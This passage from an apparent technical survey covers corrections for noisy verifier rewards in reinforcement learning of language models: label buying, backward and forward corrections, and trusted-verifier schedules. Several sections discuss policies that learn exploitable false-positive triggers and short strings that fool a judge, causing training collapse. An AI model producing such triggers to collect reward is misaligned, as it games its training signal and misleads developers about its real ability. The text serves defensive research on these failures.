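A developer can pay for correct labels instead of discarding suspect problems. The gap between the true and observed advantages is a good guide to which labels to buy, but computing it requires the correct labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore train two small classifiers to predict the gap from features of the sampled answers, such as their length and how much they agree.

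CARE estimates how likely each prompt's majority answer is to be right. It keeps the most reliable majority answers as labels, giving less weight to doubtful ones. Among the remaining prompts, it obtains labels for those with the largest predicted gap and drops the others. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels bought | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
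| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

With the largest model, CARE recovered most of the benefit of labeling every prompt, while labeling the same number of prompts at random gave no benefit. CARE also beat the method that selected prompts by their true gap. However, that method trained on the majority answer for every other prompt, right or wrong, while CARE dropped the doubtful prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that CARE's predictions are better than the true gap for selecting prompts. Dropping prompts also cut the time per training step by 21%, so the main cost is the labels.

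### The backward correction

Once the developer knows the error rates, it is possible to correct the rewards directly. For random errors, the average observed reward of an answer is $\rho^+ + J r$. Solving for $r$ suggests replacing each verdict with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 30% and $J = 0.5$, an accepted answer gets $(1 - 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4$ and a rejected one gets $-0.3/0.5 = -0.6$. A right answer then receives $0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1$ on average, and a wrong answer receives $0.3 \times 1.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0$. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, and so is the policy gradient computed from it. This method, called the *backward correction*, comes from work on training classifiers with noisy labels.

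The correction increases the variance of the verdict from 0.16 to 0.64 for a right answer and from 0.21 to 0.84 for a wrong one. In general, it divides the variance by $J^2$, so if $J$ is 0.1, the variance grows a hundredfold. A small mistake in estimating $J$ then also changes the corrected rewards a great deal.

However, if the error rates are the same for all prompts, the correction improves the expected gradient less than it seems to. Subtracting $\rho^+$ has no effect once the algorithm subtracts the group average. Dividing by $J$ scales the signal and the noise equally, so the direction of the reward gradient doesn't change. With Dr. GRPO, the correction is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by $J$ and multiplying the strength of the KL penalty by $J$. Many optimizers, such as Adam, rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of any constant factor.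 The main remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty.

The correction can change the gradient's direction if it uses separate error rates for each prompt. In the earlier example of conflicting prompts, the true gradients were (3, 0) and (−2, 1), and $J$ was 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. Dividing each prompt's uncorrected gradient by its own $J$ restores the true total, (1, 1). Dividing both by a pooled value of 0.5 gives a total of (−3, 1.8), which points in the same wrong direction as the uncorrected total. El Mansouri and colleagues use a single pair of rates for all prompts and leave separate rates to future work.

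### What the correction achieved

El Mansouri and colleagues injected random errors into the rewards and compared Dr. GRPO with and without the backward correction. The correction improved final accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, it raised Qwen3-4B's final accuracy from 24.9% to 31.6%, still far below the 52.2% reached with accurate rewards.

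They then replaced the injected errors with real reward models and estimated the error rates from their labeled sets.

| Task and reward model | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
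| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The gains reach 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, and all go in the same direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. But their cause is unclear, because the correction only rescales the reward term here. With injected errors, three of the corrected Llama-3.2-1B runs finished 2.8 to 5.4 points above the run with accurate rewards. Restoring the clean gradient can't explain why they beat a run that already used it. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. An uncorrected run with a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty would show whether the correction does anything that ordinary tuning doesn't.

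### Why standardization cancels the correction

GRPO removes even the change of scale. Substituting the corrected reward into its advantage formula gives, for positive $J$,

$$\frac{\hat r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\hat r)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat r)} = \frac{(\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r))/J}{\mathrm{std}(\tilde r)/J} = \frac{\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)}{\mathrm{std}(\tilde r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers in a group are accepted, each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.4 and −0.6.

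El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this by dividing by an estimate of the *true* reward's standard deviation. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that comes from verifier errors:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-) + (1-\bar r)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average corrected reward. If the policy is right 40% of the time, the corrected rewards in our example have a variance of 1.00 in large groups, of which errors account for 0.76. The remainder, 0.24, is exactly the true variance, $0.4 \times 0.6$. Unlike the simple rescaling under Dr. GRPO, in large groups this also undoes the shift in prompt weights described earlier.

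The estimate is unreliable in small groups. With 4 of 16 answers accepted, the average corrected reward is −0.1 and the estimated variance is −0.06, which is impossible, so the method substitutes a small positive constant. If that constant is tiny, the group gets a very large advantage, even though its 25% acceptance rate is below the false-positive rate and is no evidence that any of its answers are right.

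El Mansouri and colleagues compared the versions by training Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on GSM8K.

| Reward model | No correction | Corrected rewards, usual divisor | Corrected rewards, adjusted divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

They read the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as evidence that correcting the rewards without adjusting the divisor does harm, but it looks like variation between runs. By the algebra above, the first two columns describe the same algorithm, apart from details such as the constant that prevents division by zero. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over no correction, less than this 3.7-point drop, so these two results are weak evidence that it helps GRPO.

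### The forward correction

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the backward correction and also proposes a *forward correction*, which needs only the false-negative rate. The forward correction reweights each answer's score function so that the expected update points in the direction of the true gradient.

A simple pair of weights shows how this is possible. Give each accepted answer the weight $\rho^-$ and each rejected one the weight $-(1-\rho^-)$. The average weight of a right answer is then

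$$(1-\rho^-)\,\rho^- - \rho^-\,(1-\rho^-) = 0$$

and that of a wrong answer is

$$\rho^+\rho^- - (1-\rho^+)(1-\rho^-) = -J$$

On average, the update gives correct answers zero weight and wrong answers negative weight, so the expected step is along $J\,\nabla V$. With a false-negative rate of 20%, answers the verifier accepts get a weight of +0.2 and those it rejects get −0.8. The false-positive rate affects the length of the expected step but not its direction, so the algorithm doesn't need an estimate of it. The algorithm also never divides by $J$, so its weights stay small when the verifier is poor. Cai and colleagues report that the forward correction converges faster and remains stable under heavier noise.

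These weights equal the raw verdict minus a constant baseline of $1-\rho^-$. For random errors, the gradient's direction was already right, so this simple form doesn't correct it. Cai and colleagues build their corrections into GRPO and, according to Gupta and Joshi, apply them after standardization, which would otherwise cancel them.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send some of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi put the share sent at about 10%. Suppose the checker accepts 40% of all answers, never accepts a wrong one, and the language model marks 10% of the rejected answers as right. Then 6% of all answers are right but rejected, and 46% are right in total, so the estimated false-negative rate is 6/46, or about 13%. If the language model is too lenient, the estimate will be too high.

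Gupta and Joshi report Cai and colleagues' main results. When false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Noise could also damage abilities outside the training task. In one uncorrected run, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

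### Where the corrections fail

Both corrections assume that the chance of a reward error depends only on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer key violates this assumption. If the key lists a wrong answer that the model gives, $J$ is negative on that prompt, as described earlier, even if it is positive across the whole dataset. A correction based on the overall error rates leaves that prompt's gradient pointing the wrong way. Using the prompt's own error rates would fix the direction, but anyone who knows those rates already knows that the label is wrong and can replace it.

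Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on such training labels, with half of them wrong. Even with the true noise rate, it did not beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. The result was similar for human labeling mistakes. Models trained with the forward correction on the uncorrected BIRD database questions were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained with GRPO on corrected labels. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the correction did significantly worse than GRPO on the same faulty data.

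Exploitable errors cause the same problem. In the example with "as required", the backward correction gives every wrong answer containing that phrase a reward of 1.4, because the verifier accepts them all. The average reward over all wrong answers is still zero, but the policy can learn to produce the ones that earn 1.4.

Correcting such errors requires information about individual answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes checking a random share $a$ of the accepted answers and subtracting $1/a$ from the reward of each one that proves wrong. With $a = 0.25$, a wrong accepted answer gets a reward of 1 if unchecked and −3 if checked, which averages to zero. This holds for every wrong answer separately, so no trigger has a positive average reward. The checks add noise, however, giving the reward of a wrong accepted answer a variance of 3 in this example. The method also leaves false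 negatives uncorrected, because it checks only accepted answers.

### Using a trusted verifier on some steps

Another option is to use a trusted verifier for whole training steps. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that tested this. When the trusted verifier was used every 10 steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

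The earlier natural-gradient condition for triggers that work only some of the time helps explain these numbers. With a trusted step every 10 steps, a trigger that always fools the ordinary verifier still works 90% of the time, so the other answers must be right more than 90% of the time to stop it from spreading. With a trusted step every 2 steps, that threshold falls to 50%. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that the models did not exploit "python" when the trigger worked half the time. These thresholds are only rough because GRPO's standardization changes them.

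### What better verifiers gain

The most common remedy for reward errors is a more accurate verifier, but higher accuracy often improves training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi compare several verifiers.

| Change to the verifier | Gain in the trained policy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks rejected answers (TinyV) | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step |
| A language model supplements the rules | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
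| A trained verifier, xVerify, replaces a rule-based one | 0.8 points | Not given |

xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based checker on a fixed test set, yet it added the least. Accuracy still matters at the extremes. In another study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

Rechecking only rejected answers can fix false negatives but can't remove false positives, and it may add some. To remove an exploitable false positive, a developer must change how the verifier treats the input that triggers it. In one experiment, researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge and then trained the judge to reject them. This cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 per run and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a fresh search found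 new strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the judge needs testing again after each repair.

The easiest way to deal with faulty tests and labels is often to fix them directly. Zhang predicted which test suites would accept wrong programs by auditing 16 sampled programs per task, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. Repairs also need checking. In a study of tests that language models had written to catch such false positives, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution, replacing false positives with false negatives.

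Formal proofs can sometimes substitute for missing labels. One method accepts the policy's majority answer only if Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can verify it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on true labels. Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, so a mistranslated problem can still produce a wrong reward.

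### Matching the remedy to the error

| Error | Remedy | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal rates on all prompts | Train longer; backward correction if the KL penalty matters | Gains in all 16 tests with injected errors (El Mansouri and colleagues) | May be no better than tuning the learning rate and penalty; extra samples didn't close the accuracy gap (*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*) |
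| Random, different rates on each prompt | Divide by each prompt type's own $J$ | Follows from the gradient formula | Needs many labels; very noisy when $J$ is small |
| Right answers rejected for their format | Recheck rejections; forward correction | 2.6 to 2.8 points from rechecking; 31.2 against 20.4 from the correction (Gupta and Joshi) | The second verifier's false positives often go unreported |
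| Wrong answer key | Correct the labels | 5.7 to 12.1 points on database questions (Zhu and Kang) | The forward correction failed even with the true noise rate |
| Wrong majority-vote labels | Buy labels for selected prompts and drop doubtful ones | 43.6% with a fifth of the labels, 44.6% with all (Wang, Lu and colleagues) | Depends on classifiers that predict which labels matter |
| Rewards unrelated to the answer on some prompts | Select prompts by gradient alignment | Corrupted share cut from 50% to 17.8% at the start (Yang, Du and colleagues) | Share rose to 29.9% by step 100; untested on exploitable errors |
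| Exploitable false positives | Trusted verifier every 2 steps; harden the judge; audit accepted answers | The first two prevented collapse in small experiments (Gupta and Joshi) | The trigger persists or new ones appear; audits add noise |
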